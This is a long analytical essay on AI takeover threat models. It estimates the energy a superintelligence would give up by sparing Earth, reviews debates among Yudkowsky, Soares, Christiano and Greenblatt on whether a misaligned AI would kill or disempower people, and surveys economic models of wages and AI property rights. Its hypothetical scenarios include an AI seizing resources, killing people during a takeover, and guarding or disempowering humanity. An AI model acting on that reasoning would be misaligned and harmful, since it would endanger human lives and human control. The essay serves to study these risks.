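Events since 2022 have partly supported his view. Grace described a possible future in which customers mostly wanted systems that turn an input into an output, like the image generator DALL-E, but companies now sell agents that pursue a task for hours or days. Developers evidently want agents that persist at assigned tasks, which is different from wanting agents that seek ever more resources. A customer who hired an agent to fix software would not want it to take over other people's computers to do so. Market pressure can discourage such behavior only where customers or developers notice it, so tests of how real models behave matter more here than another theorem.

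Yudkowsky gives good reason to doubt that every developer will be content with modest AI. If OpenAI stopped, he expects that Meta or a dozen start-ups would carry on, and one ambitious superintelligence could be enough to cause a conflict over resources. But his argument assumes that nobody stops the competing companies, and he points to an international treaty that would.

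## Estimates of the energy and space at stake, and the cost of sparing Earth

An AI that always wanted more energy might still leave people their share if it valued them slightly and that share was small enough. Premise 6 is that AI does not value human survival enough to give up the resources it requires. Nobody knows what a superintelligence would value, but physics makes it possible to estimate how much it would have to give up.

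### From today's energy use to the Sun's output

The Sun emits about 3.8×10²⁶ watts, and Earth intercepts about 1.7×10¹⁷ watts of that, or one part in 2.2 billion. Humanity uses roughly 2×10¹³ watts. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts the world's total energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, which averages 1.9×10¹³ watts. The International Energy Agency (IEA) figure is 655 exajoules, or 2.1×10¹³ watts, according to Bayern Innovativ's *IEA sees rising demand for electricity worldwide* (2026).

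The two totals differ by only about an eighth of one doubling, which hardly matters here. Energy use would have to double about 13 times to match the sunlight reaching Earth, and about 44 times to match the Sun's whole output. At the Energy Institute's 2025 growth rate of 1.7%, each doubling would take 41 years. The IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025* gives a rate of 1.3%, at which each doubling would take 54 years.

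| Growth in energy use | Matches sunlight reaching Earth | Matches the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% a year | About 540 years | About 1,800 years |
| 10% a year | About 95 years | About 320 years |
| Doubling every year | 13 years | 44 years |

For industry to double its energy use every year, robots would probably have to build and run factories with hardly any human labour. If this were possible, the last few doublings would add far more to energy use than all the earlier ones combined. One year before industry used as much energy as the Sun emits, it would be using half that much.

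### Heat on Earth

Heat would become a problem for growth on Earth long before the thirteenth doubling, because nearly all the energy machines use ends up as heat. Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space, and it has to get warmer to radiate more. The power an object radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so radiating 1% more power takes a temperature about 0.25% higher. Earth radiates to space like an object at 255 kelvin (−18 °C), so it would have to warm by about 0.6 °C to radiate 1% more.

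Earth absorbs about 1.2×10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. Machines that released heat equal to 1% of that, 1.2×10¹⁵ watts, would eventually warm the planet by about 0.6 °C. Feedbacks, such as the extra water vapour that warmer air holds, would probably raise this to about 2 °C. The machines' heat would be about 60 times what humanity's energy use produces now, a level that energy use would reach after only six doublings.

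Thirteen doublings of energy use on Earth would be far worse. If the energy came from a source such as nuclear fusion, it would warm the planet by about 60 °C even without feedbacks. Some electronics could keep working in that heat, but people and crops could not survive.

Solar panels on the ground largely avoid this problem, since they use sunlight that Earth would mostly have absorbed anyway, but they take up land. At a good average output of 40 watts per square metre, producing 1.2×10¹⁵ watts would take 30 million square kilometres, which is a fifth of the world's land and nearly twice its cropland. An AI could also shade Earth from space to offset its own heat, but this would reduce the light reaching plants.

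Today's AI is far below these limits. The IEA estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, an average of 47 gigawatts. This would have to double 14 to 15 times to reach 1% of the sunlight Earth absorbs. But if it doubled every year, rising temperatures would give people little warning. A year before use reached that level, the heat would eventually cause only about 0.3 °C of warming before feedbacks, and the oceans would delay much of that.

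### How long AI would need Earth

Industry in space would avoid both problems, because its collectors would take no land and most of its heat would miss Earth. Milan W suggested that a superintelligence might find it easier to collect solar power in orbit than to take the energy people use. That depends on when building in space becomes cheaper than building on Earth.

Companies have started to test putting data centres in orbit. In November 2025 Google announced Project Suncatcher, a plan for solar-powered satellites that carry its AI chips, with two prototypes due by early 2027. Google calculated that a solar panel in the right orbit can produce up to eight times as much energy as one on Earth. Launches now cost very roughly $1,500 to $3,000 per kilogram. Google estimated that the price might fall to about $200 by the mid-2030s, and that launching a satellite would then cost about as much,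 per unit of power, as a data centre on Earth spends on energy. Also in November 2025, the start-up Starcloud put a satellite with a single Nvidia H100 chip into orbit. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US communications regulator for permission to launch up to a million data-centre satellites.

Even the boldest of these plans is small compared with humanity's energy use. SpaceX has described launching a million tonnes of satellites a year, which would add 100 gigawatts of computing each time. That is 0.5% of the power humanity uses today, so matching today's use would take 200 years at that rate. Building and launching the satellites would also require mines, chip factories and launch sites on Earth, so an AI that relied on the satellites would still need Earth's industry.

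An AI would become independent of Earth only when machines in space could make more machines from local materials. Philip Metzger and colleagues estimated in 2013 that about 12 tonnes of equipment, landed on the Moon over about 20 years, could start a self-sustaining robot industry there. They assumed the robots could make nearly everything they need from lunar soil, which nobody has yet demonstrated on the Moon. Computer chips would be among the hardest things to make, but they are light enough to import from Earth for a long time.

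A Dyson swarm is the end point of such growth. In 2013, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford, worked out how robots could build one from Mercury. The robots would mine the planet and turn the material into solar collectors, which would power more mining. On Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, dismantling Mercury would take about three decades.

The main constraint on this plan would be the time needed to mine, refine and manufacture, not energy. Suppose that a collector weighs one kilogram per square metre and turns a third of the sunlight at Mercury's distance into useful power, or about 3 kilowatts per square metre. Lifting another kilogram off Mercury takes about 9 megajoules, which a square metre of collector supplies in 50 minutes. Armstrong and Sandberg simply assumed that each cycle takes five years. Collectors of this weight could surround the Sun at Mercury's distance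 using only about an eighth of the planet's mass. A superintelligence could therefore capture nearly all the Sun's light without taking any material from Earth.

Until then, people would account for a much larger share of the energy within an AI's reach. If its industry on Earth used enough energy to warm the planet by 0.6 °C before feedbacks, humanity's present energy use would equal about 1.6% of that amount. It would equal about 5×10⁻¹⁴ of the energy collected by a completed Dyson swarm. Sparing people would therefore mean giving up the largest share of available energy early on, when an AI would also be most likely to need their factories and cooperation.

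### The price of a gap in the swarm

Yudkowsky, in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, calculates how much energy an AI would give up by leaving a gap in a Dyson swarm so that Earth kept its sunlight. It would lose 4.5×10⁻¹⁰ of the Sun's output, the share that Earth intercepts. The same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77.

Keeping people alive could take much less than that. A human body runs on about 100 watts, so Yudkowsky puts the power needed for all 8 billion people at 800 gigawatts.

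| What people keep | Power in watts | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| Enough to run 8 billion bodies | 8×10¹¹ | 2×10⁻¹⁵ |
| Today's human energy use | 2×10¹³ | 5×10⁻¹⁴ |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 1.7×10¹⁷ | 4.5×10⁻¹⁰ |

The smallest figure would leave people with only food, which someone else would have to make very efficiently. Crops turn only a percent or so of sunlight into food at best, and people also depend on forests, oceans and a stable climate. Keeping Earth as it is therefore means keeping nearly all of its sunlight.

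With a simple hole in the swarm, the AI would lose more sunlight than Yudkowsky's figure. Because the Sun is much wider than Earth, a hole at Mercury's distance would have to be about 860,000 kilometres across for everyone on the day side to see the whole Sun. That is about 1.4×10⁻⁵ of the swarm's area, or 30,000 times his figure. Most of the light passing through the hole would miss Earth, though, and the AI could catch it with more collectors farther out. With enough of those, the loss would approach Yudkowsky's figure.

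The swarm's heat is a bigger problem. If the collectors were closer to the Sun than Earth is and radiated their waste heat equally in all directions, Earth would receive about as much power in infrared as it now gets in sunlight, on top of the sunlight coming through the gap, and would warm by about 60 °C. One respondent to *Quick polls on AGI doom* (2025), an informal survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that the AI would have to direct that infrared away from Earth, but thinks this would take negligible resources compared with those of other galaxies.

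Sparing Earth looks like a bigger sacrifice if the AI wants matter as well as light. Earth makes up about half the combined mass of the four rocky planets, so the AI would give up about half the rock and metal close to the Sun. It could get more from the moons and cores of the giant planets or from other stars, but this would take time.

### The price of a delay

For an AI, the main drawback of sparing Earth is probably delay. Expanding its industry as fast as possible would wreck Earth's climate, and avoiding this would slow it down. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (autumn 2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimates that the delay would probably be less than a month and very likely less than a year. He estimates that the AI would lose well under a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach.

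Cosmology supports an estimate of that size. The universe is expanding, so galaxies keep moving permanently out of reach, even for a spacecraft travelling at almost the speed of light. Such a spacecraft could still reach anything within about 16.5 billion light-years, but that radius shrinks by about one light-year a year. The reachable volume shrinks three times as fast in proportion, by about one part in 5.5 billion a year. A month's delay would therefore put about one part in 66 billion of that volume out of reach.

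These shares are tiny only for an AI that cares about the distant future as much as the present. If it discounted the future by 5% a year, as a business might, a month's delay would lose it about 0.4% of everything it expected to gain. That is almost 300 million times the share a perfectly patient AI would lose. Greenblatt lists impatience as one of the main reasons why a slight concern for people might not save them. He adds that impatience would make a takeover less likely, because an impatient AI would care less about distant rewards and be readier to accept a deal with people.

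An AI could also save people without saving Earth. It might let the oceans boil and keep everyone in shelters, or scan their brains and run the scans on computers. Greenblatt estimates that preserving only the scans might take about a trillionth of the AI's resources. He counts scanning people without their consent as killing them, unless they would accept it on reflection.

### Why an indifferent AI would not pay

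Yudkowsky uses the $77 to argue that being able to give something up easily is not a reason to do it. Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger $77, but he won't unless he wants to. An AI that cared nothing for people would lose a little by leaving the gap and gain nothing, so it would close the gap. Yudkowsky adds that if someone did make an AI care about people, the size of the solar system would hardly matter, because a fraction of the sunlight falling on Earth would be enough to keep everyone alive.

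Yudkowsky's argument is a good answer to the claim that a misaligned superintelligence would be safe simply because there is so much energy elsewhere, but it works only against that claim. He notes that even if Arnault gave $77 to causes at random until his money ran out, he would be very unlikely to fund any particular one. But people would hardly be a random cause to an AI that they had built and trained on their own writing, although that familiarity could lead it to dislike them as well as to like them.

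Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) gives two further reasons why an indifferent AI would kill people. One is the energy stored in living things. Soares argues that AI could mine asteroids and still burn the biosphere, and that it would do both if the biosphere yielded more energy than it took to collect. He recalls, without having checked the figure for years, that burning a square metre of biosphere yields about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area.

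His figure is about right for land. Living things contain roughly 550 billion tonnes of carbon, which would release about 2×10²² joules if burned. That is about as much energy as the land receives from the Sun in eight days. It is also about 30 years of humanity's energy use, so an AI whose industry was still confined to Earth could have reason to burn it. But the Sun emits the same amount in about 50 microseconds, so for an AI with a Dyson swarm, the biosphere would be worth burning only if the AI gave it no value at all.

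Soares also expects the biosphere to freeze once the AI encloses the Sun. It might not freeze if the swarm radiated enough infrared towards Earth, but plants can't live on infrared, so the food supply would still collapse.

His other reason, which MIRI also gives, is that people could build a rival superintelligence. He thinks it would be easier to take people apart than to watch everyone closely enough to stop them.

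A reader replying to Soares argued that having several superintelligent guards watch each person would not take much energy compared with what the people themselves use. If each guard needed 20 watts, as a human brain does, ten guards for each of 8 billion people would use 1.6×10¹² watts, or about 4×10⁻¹⁵ of the Sun's output. An AI could also close the few factories that make advanced chips. Either method would leave people alive but disempowered. A completely indifferent AI would still choose whichever method was safest for itself and used the fewest resources, so the small amount of energy needed to guard people helps them only if the AI cares about them at least a little.

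### How little concern would be enough

Paul Christiano, who previously led alignment research at OpenAI, objects that Soares never puts a number on what the AI would gain. Christiano guesses that keeping Earth livable would delay an AI by more like a month than a year, and that killing everyone would increase its resources by between one part in a billion and one part in a trillion. Even a tiny preference for or against human survival would outweigh so small a gain, so he thinks the argument should be about whether an AI would have such a preference, which Soares's essay mostly leaves aside.

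Christiano compares this with how people behave. A trillionth of the world's income is about $100 a year, and most societies would spend far more than that on protecting the environment, on not killing people they mostly don't care about, or even on treating fictional characters well. He thinks trained systems will probably have messy goals, and sees many ways an AI could come to care slightly about the civilisation that made it. He can imagine putting the chance that an AI would care in this way as low as 50%, but not 10%.

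His comparison assumes that an AI would set aside a share of its resources for minor concerns, as rich people often do. An AI could instead give human survival a fixed value, and a tiny share of the reachable universe is enormous in absolute terms. The reachable universe contains something like 20 billion galaxies with about 100 billion stars each, so a billionth of it is roughly 20 galaxies.

An example in a reader's reply to Greenblatt shows how much this matters. The AI in it loses one unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 units for each star it can use, so all 8 billion people are worth 8 million stars to it. The reader thinks such an AI would slow its expansion to spare them. It would wait only about ten minutes, though, because each second of delay puts more than 10,000 stars out of reach. An AI that gave human survival a millionth of its total concern would also care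 only a little about people, but it would wait for thousands of years.

Human behaviour gives some support to each possibility. People often give a roughly constant share of their income to charity, but they also refuse to protect a species or a landscape above a certain price. For AI, the answer might depend on how training shapes its goals. If its concern for people worked like a rule against killing, the number of stars it could gain might make no difference. If it added up the value of everything in the universe, waiting even ten minutes would have no value to it.

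Soares replied that he thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something resembling people. He expects such an AI to build its own improved version of humanity rather than leave the existing one alone, which he counts as killing everyone. He also thinks getting an AI to care about people even slightly, in a way that lasts as it becomes more capable, is almost as hard as solving the whole alignment problem.

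Christiano acknowledges that his argument applies equally to preferences against human survival. Soares is right that even a preference *for* something like people could be harmful. For example, an AI with a slight wish for happier-looking humans might satisfy it by altering them. Because an AI would give up few resources by sparing Earth, little would stop it from acting on even weak preferences about humans, including harmful ones.

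### How many people would die

Christiano still gives about a 50% chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people. He thinks three causes are each more likely than an AI that kills people for their resources because it doesn't care about them at all:

1. AI systems fight each other, and one of them grabs resources from people or expands recklessly in order to win. He considers this the most likely cause.
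2. A fairly weak AI kills many people while taking over, perhaps by carrying out threats or because it can't otherwise be sure that they won't stop it.
3. An AI wants something that conflicts with human survival, such as turning Earth in particular into a giant data centre, or it is too impatient to accept a delay, or it dislikes people.

The cosmic estimate of one part in billions doesn't apply to a war between AI systems, where one side could lose almost everything by delaying a few days, even though the civilisation of AIs as a whole would lose almost nothing. It also doesn't apply to a weak AI, which might lose its only chance of taking over by being careful with human lives.

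Christiano also considers a wrecked climate a more important and more plausible way for people to die than a Dyson swarm. The heat calculation supports him on timing, since industry could overheat Earth after six doublings, long before anyone could enclose the Sun.

Others have estimated how many people would die if AI took over. A participant in the discussion of Soares's essay first gave a 50% chance that AI would kill over 99% of people, and later reduced this to about 20%. In his 2025 notes, Greenblatt estimates a 25% chance of extinction, with about half of all people dying on average.

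He gets there by adding up separate causes. He thinks it 85% likely that an AI that had taken over would have at least a small motivation to keep people alive. He gives about a 15% chance that this motivation would fail to save them, for instance because the AI was impatient or competing in an industrial race. That leaves about a 72% chance (85% of 85%) that most people survive the AI's industrial growth, which he raises to about 75% because the AI might not want to grow quickly. Of his 25% chance of extinction, 15 points come from growth, 4 from the AI wanting to kill or drastically alter people, and most of the rest from the takeover itself.

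Part of the 85% rests on speculation. Greenblatt thinks that aliens or other distant civilisations might reward an AI for keeping humans alive, and that an AI might spare humanity in the hope of that reward. Soares finds it plausible that an AI would store scans of human brains to sell to aliens one day, but most people would not count that as surviving.

John Clark Levin (2026) expects the outcome to be close to all or nothing. Including the possibility that AI never takes over, he gives a 29% chance of extinction or near-extinction, a 63% chance that AI kills fewer than 1% of people, and an 8% chance of anything in between. If AI does take over, he expects about 89% of people to die. His main reason is that people would fight rather than wait while the oceans heated up, and would either win early or lose the armies, hospitals and power grids keeping everyone else alive. He also doubts that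 a rogue AI would carefully weigh human lives against galaxies, because when today's models defy people, they are usually hallucinating or acting out a malicious role.

Levin's doubt applies to everyone who uses these cosmic ratios, including Yudkowsky. An AI that doesn't calculate consistently might kill people even when doing so greatly harms its own interests, or spare them for no good reason. Levin supports his forecast with a comparison to airliner crashes, which seldom kill about half of the passengers. The comparison is weak evidence, because wars and famines often kill only part of a population.

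Greenblatt thinks that disagreements of this size should have little effect on what people do, because a takeover that killed nobody would still leave humanity disempowered. But the difference matters a great deal to many people. In the poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, about 80% of the 21 respondents did not count disempowerment alone as doom. The sample is tiny and unrepresentative, but it suggests that forecasts of "doom" mean little unless they specify which outcome they cover.

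### Scarcity or indifference

Changing one number at a time shows what drives these forecasts. The reader who proposed the example with stars put the chance that a misaligned AI would care about people even slightly at no more than 10–15%, while Greenblatt put it at 85%. Replacing 85% with 12% lowers the chance that most people survive the AI's growth from about 72% to about 10%. Reducing the share of resources needed to spare Earth from a billionth to a trillionth would hardly change Greenblatt's result, because he worries mainly about impatience, competition and error.

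So for a patient superintelligence with no serious rivals, whether it cares about people at all matters far more than how much energy there is. Premise 6 requires an AI whose concern for people is absent, distorted, or too small in absolute terms for it to give up a few stars for them. The physical estimates don't measure how likely such an AI is.

The amount of energy matters more for the less capable AI that would come first. While its industry is still on Earth, it would compete with people for land, electricity and a liveable temperature, and sparing them could require it to give up a noticeable share of its resources. A government could limit that competition by capping energy use or taxing waste heat, as long as it still had the power to enforce the rules.

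## Economic models of humans and AI sharing scarce resources

A market can divide scarce land and energy between people and AI without force by selling them to the highest bidder. If AI preferred buying to taking, premise 7, that no deal, law or rival restrains AI, would be false. But a peaceful market can still leave people unable to afford food. The economic questions are therefore whether a much stronger party gains more from trade than from theft, and whether the weaker party would earn enough to live on.

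### What comparative advantage guarantees

Yudkowsky explains comparative advantage with two imaginary countries that each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. They work at these speeds:

| | 10 hot dogs | 15 buns |
|---|---|---|
| Freedonia | 6 hours | 4 hours |
| Sylvania | 10 hours | 10 hours |

Without trade, Freedonia has to work 26 hours and Sylvania 50. Suppose instead that Freedonia makes 15 hot dogs and 60 buns, Sylvania makes 45 hot dogs, and Freedonia trades 30 buns for 15 of Sylvania's hot dogs. Both then get what they want, but Freedonia works only 25 hours and Sylvania 45. Freedonia gains even though it is faster at making both goods, because it could make 2.25 buns in the time it takes to make a hot dog, and Sylvania sells hot dogs for two buns each.

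If Freedonia became a thousand times faster at both jobs, the same trade would still save Sylvania five hours, but it would save Freedonia only 3.6 seconds. If arranging the trade took longer than that, Freedonia would make its own hot dogs.

The theorem compares trade with no trade, not with conquest, which, as Yudkowsky points out, could be more profitable for European colonists. It also doesn't guarantee that the gains from trade are enough to live on. If the Sylvanians had only 40 hours to make the food they needed, they would go hungry with or without trade. And the theorem assumes that they can always produce for themselves instead, which they can't do if someone outbids them for their farmland.

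### How wages could fall below the cost of living

In Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), Matthew Barnett argues that full automation, meaning AI and robots that can do every job, could eventually have this effect. In a competitive market, a worker's wage equals the value of what one more worker adds to output. Barnett uses the formula

output = A × L^a × K^b × W^c, where a + b + c = 1

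L is labour, including AI workers, K is machines and buildings, W is land, and A is the level of technology. If L, K and W all doubled, output would double and wages would stay the same. But investment can't create more land, so as L and K grow, each worker has less land to work with.

Suppose c is 0.1 and L and K grow a thousandfold on the same land. The wage, measured in goods in general, only halves, and doubling A would offset that. But the rent on an acre rises about 500-fold, so an hour's pay rents only a thousandth as much land as before. This is a much bigger problem for people who need land to grow food than for people who want cheap software.

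A similar calculation works for energy. Suppose that AI can do an hour of a person's work with one kilowatt-hour of electricity and $5 worth of equipment. No employer would pay a person more than that. Suppose also that people work ten hours a day and need 20 kilowatt-hours a day for food, water and shelter, which is about a third of humanity's present energy use per head. Leaving out all their other expenses gives these figures:

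| Price of a kilowatt-hour | Highest hourly wage | Earnings per day | Cost of living per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $5.10 | $51 | $2 |
| $1 | $6 | $60 | $20 |
| $5 | $10 | $100 | $100 |
| $10 | $15 | $150 | $200 |

If an hour of work produces goods worth $15 and the supply of energy is fixed, companies will keep adding AI workers and bidding for energy until the price of energy reaches $10. People then earn three times as much as at the start but can't afford to live.

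This result assumes that energy is scarce and that AI does a day's work on 10 kilowatt-hours, half of what a person needs. If new power stations could supply any amount of energy at 10 cents, the price would never rise. If AI used three kilowatt-hours for each hour of work, wages would stay above the cost of living whatever the price of energy. Barnett expects AI to end up more efficient than people, who tire and forget things.

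Barnett guesses there is a one in three chance that wages will fall below subsistence within 20 years, and a two in three chance within 100. He thinks better technology could keep wages up for a long time, but not forever. Even if productivity grew only 1% a year, it would multiply by about 10¹²⁹ over 30,000 years, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

People have starved before because others outbid them for food. The economist Amartya Sen estimated that Bengal had more food in 1943 than in 1941. But wartime spending helped push up the price of rice, which nearly tripled in eight months. Farm labourers' wages rose much less, and two to three million people died. Other researchers think the harvest was worse than Sen believed, but the famine still hit landless labourers much harder than farmers who grew their own rice.

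### Two populations on the same land

Korinek (2018), in *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, treats people and machines as two populations that live off the same fixed resources. In 1798 Thomas Malthus had argued that a population grows until its members can barely feed themselves. In the simplest version of Korinek's model, output is

Y = T^α × (Ah·Lh + Am·Lm)^(1−α)

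T is the fixed supply of land and energy, Lh and Lm are the numbers of people and machines, and Ah and Am are their productivity. Each population grows when its members get more than their upkeep requires and shrinks when they get less.

The number of machines grows until each one earns only enough to cover its upkeep. The human wage is then that upkeep divided by the number of people whose work one machine can do. If a machine costs $10 a day to run and does the work of 100 people, the human wage falls to 10 cents a day.

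People can survive on such a wage if they own the land. Landowners receive a share α of output, and output grows as machines multiply. In the best case for people, they collect all of this rent and the machines get only their upkeep. Korinek notes that people might own the machines in this case, or the machines might be "emancipated but broke". If machines owned the land, they could run an economy entirely for themselves. Korinek considers it a fallacy to think they would need people as customers.

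He also proves that if machines keep improving, human wages and numbers fall towards zero unless at least one of these conditions holds:

- People keep all the rent, and AI has no property rights.
- AI has no use for any of the fixed resources that go into the goods people consume.
- AI needs something that only human labour can produce.

Full automation rules out the last condition. The condition about resources is the economic equivalent of two species having niches that don't overlap. It isn't met today, because data centres use land and electricity, which people also use, though it might be closer to being met if AI moved its industry into space. People would therefore have to rely mainly on ownership, which depends on the law.

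In *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*, Korinek and Stiglitz (2018) describe how the decline might unfold. At first AI would bid up the price of things like silicon, which people hardly use, and people would benefit from cheaper goods. Later it would compete with people for land and energy. The human population could then shrink without anyone starving, if people decided they couldn't afford to raise children.

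Korinek and Stiglitz suggest forbidding people to sell their land and energy rights to AI, which might be more patient than people and able to pay more. American history gives some reason for such a ban. In 1887 Congress began to divide reservations into private plots that their owners could eventually sell. By 1934 Native Americans' land had shrunk from 138 million acres to 48 million because of sales, unpaid taxes and the government's disposal of land it called surplus.

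### Wages before and after full automation

Several recent models are more optimistic. *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that workers' share of US national income fell from 67.8% to 58.4% between 1987 and 2019, and estimates that more automation would lower the share further but raise average wages. *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) also finds that workers' share falls while average wages rise. In its model, wages fall only if AI can replace labour more easily than existing estimates imply.

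Those estimates come from economies in which machines still depend on human labour. Full automation, where AI could replace labour completely, is far beyond the point where wages start to fall in that model. In a talk published as *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek says that AI will probably raise wages until automation reaches some threshold, and that wages will then collapse suddenly. If so, rising wages in the coming years would not show that people are safe from a later collapse.

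The process could still be slow or uneven. In the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP is 32% higher by 2030 and wages for cognitive work are 11.5% lower than they would be without AI, while other wages grow faster. Physical work may take longer to automate. In an example from *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), labour's share of income settles near one half after AI takes over cognitive work, and reaches zero only by year 100.

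In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) studies what happens once computers can do all work. A person's wage then depends on the cost of the computing that would replace them. Labour's share of income falls towards zero, because the amount of computing grows and the number of people doesn't. Restrepo cites an estimate that computing could eventually reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second. Eight billion human brains, at 10¹⁸ operations a second each, would amount to less than one part in 10²⁶ of that.

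Yet workers' total pay in his model never falls below its level before AI. If it did, a group of workers could set up a zone without AI, produce what they used to produce, and earn more. Restrepo, who sits on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council, acknowledges that this argument fails if production needs other finite resources, because the zone would have to compete with the AI economy for them. He expects the damage to be limited, since AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. Even if it didn't, he argues, wages and land rents together would still rise.

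That last point largely reconciles his model with Korinek's, because in both, people as a group can get richer while those who own no land get poorer. The models differ mainly in how scarce land and energy become, which depends on how fast AI's industry grows and whether it leaves Earth.

### Owners and wage earners

In the energy example above, a person needs 20 kilowatt-hours a day, or an average of about 830 watts. Someone who owned solar panels with that average output could meet this need however high energy prices rose. That takes about 4,000 watts of capacity, which costs about $4,000 today at the price of a large solar farm, roughly $1 per watt. This insurance is cheap as long as people buy it before prices rise.

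Many people own no such assets. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel, reports that about 25% of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and that 42% held no stocks in 2022. The poorer half of Americans have about half their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes. An ordinary house is of little use to an automated economy, and most of its value comes from the building and from being near other people. The price of the median US house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana, which might be worth far more once solar farms and robot factories compete for space.

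Poor countries have a similar problem. They have been catching up with rich ones by combining their underused labour with imported machines, and Trammell expects this to stop working once labour no longer matters. Each country's wealth relative to the others would then stay roughly where its initial capital put it. He thinks a steeply progressive global tax on capital would be almost the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme.

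In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect most people to be much better off even if wages collapse, because they will have other income, such as returns on investments. All three work at Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all jobs. Their optimism is consistent with Barnett's forecast about wages, but people without investments would depend on governments or charity.

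Governments would need new things to tax, since wage taxes would bring in less and less. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood recommend relying on consumption taxes while people still do most of the consuming. They also favour taxing the income from fixed resources, such as land, radio frequencies and orbital slots for satellites, because a tax doesn't reduce the supply of something nobody can produce.

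Consumption taxes would fail if AI used most of the output for its own purposes. Korinek and Lockwood model an AI that owns all the capital, and ask how much of it people should tax each year. In their simplest case, the best tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. If the AI's capital would grow by 20% a year untaxed, a 4% tax reduces this to about 15%, and people's income grows at the same rate. A 20% tax would bring in five times as much in the first year, but the capital would shrink by 4% a year, and after about nine years people would receive less than under the lower tax. With different assumptions about how people value future income, the best rate rises to about 11%.

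In *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation* (2023), Bond and Kremens favour using taxes to pay for a basic income. In the energy example, an income of $100 a day is five times the cost of living when energy costs $1 but only half the cost of living when energy costs $10, so the payment would have to follow prices. Korinek and Stiglitz therefore propose regularly adjusting such payments to the price of scarce resources.

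Any of these policies could prevent starvation without violence, as long as the government can tax the richest party in the economy and still wants to once it no longer needs its citizens' work.

### Whether AI would respect human property

Taxes and investments protect people only if AI obeys the law. Guive Assadi, in *The case for AI property rights*, argues that AIs that own property would have a selfish reason to obey it. His example is Alaska, whose wealth, excluding federal property, is about $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to take that wealth, and would easily win a war with Alaska. He thinks they refrain mainly because people elsewhere would fear that their property was next, and would stop working and investing. When the Bolsheviks seized factories and crops after 1917, industrial output fell by about 80%, though there was also a civil war.

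Unlike an earlier proposal for legal rights in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Assadi's argument doesn't require AI to need human workers. Even if people lived entirely on rents and dividends, robbing them would make every other owner worry about their own property.

Daniel Filan, interviewing Assadi in episode 48 of AXRP (2026), objected that AIs could respect one another's property and not ours. Alaskans, he said, do useful work and resemble other Americans, but if people produced nothing, AIs could take their property and still protect everyone who was productive. Assadi answered that better models will eventually make every AI obsolete too. An older AI living on its savings would be in the same position as people, so it would not want a rule that the unproductive lose their property.

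That answer works only for AIs that expect to become obsolete and want to keep their wealth afterwards. An AI whose developers could keep upgrading it would be at less risk of obsolescence, and one that cared only about its goals might leave all its wealth to a successor that shared them.

History also shows that owners can deny another group's property rights and still feel secure in their own. In the 1830s the United States forced the Cherokees off their land while it protected the property of white settlers, who didn't conclude that they would be next. Assadi replies that the removals harmed Americans too, because other tribes stopped trusting their treaties. But that harm didn't prevent the removals.

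Assadi, who also works at Mechanize, accepts that his argument fails if a single AI becomes more powerful than everyone else combined, since it would have no other owners to reassure. He puts the chance of a software-driven intelligence explosion at 5–10%. He last edited the essay in January 2026, before METR reported that the pace of Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled.

Until AI has its own industry, it has a more practical reason to cooperate with people. Dwarkesh Patel, in *give ais a stake in the future*, observes that people own the chips, factories and power stations. An AI that started its own civilisation in the desert would grow more slowly than rivals that leased what they needed from people. Leasing has this advantage only as long as people own things that AI can't easily build for itself.

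Markets may also affect how much of its effort an AI puts toward its own goals. In one version of the model in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), automation makes useful work more rewarding, so AI diverts less of its capacity from that work, which lowers the risk of a loss shared by everyone. But AI diverts more when there is more AI capacity, so the benefit can disappear if automation leads companies to build more AI.

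Assadi's proposal is also in tension with Korinek's model. Letting AI own property may make it less likely to rob people, but it also lets AI save, invest and outbid them for land. Secure property rights would not help people who had no property to begin with. A policy could combine the two ideas by letting AI own shares and equipment while reserving enough land and energy for people, as Korinek and Stiglitz suggest.

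### What data centres use today

AI already competes with households for electricity, though on a much smaller scale than in these models. Data centres, many of which do work unrelated to AI, used about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, according to the IEA. The share is much higher in some places, such as Ireland, where data centres used 22% that year, more than all the country's urban homes.

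The clearest effect on bills is in PJM, a power grid that serves 67 million people in the eastern United States. PJM holds auctions to pay power stations to be available when demand is highest. The price rose from $29 per megawatt per day for the year starting in June 2024 to $270 the next year and $329 the year after. PJM's independent market monitor attributed $23.1 billion, almost half the cost of the three auctions covering June 2025 to May 2028, to data centres, including some not yet built. If households pay a little over a third of this, in line with their share of electricity use, a household of two or three people would pay roughly $9 a month.

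Demand from data centres doesn't always raise electricity prices. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consultancy Brattle found that between 2019 and 2024, US states where electricity demand grew faster tended to have smaller price increases. Much of a bill pays for existing wires and power stations, and more customers can share that cost. Prices rise when demand grows faster than supply, as has happened in PJM. US households paid about 5% more per kilowatt-hour in 2025 than in 2024, but storms, gas prices and the replacement of old equipment also contributed.

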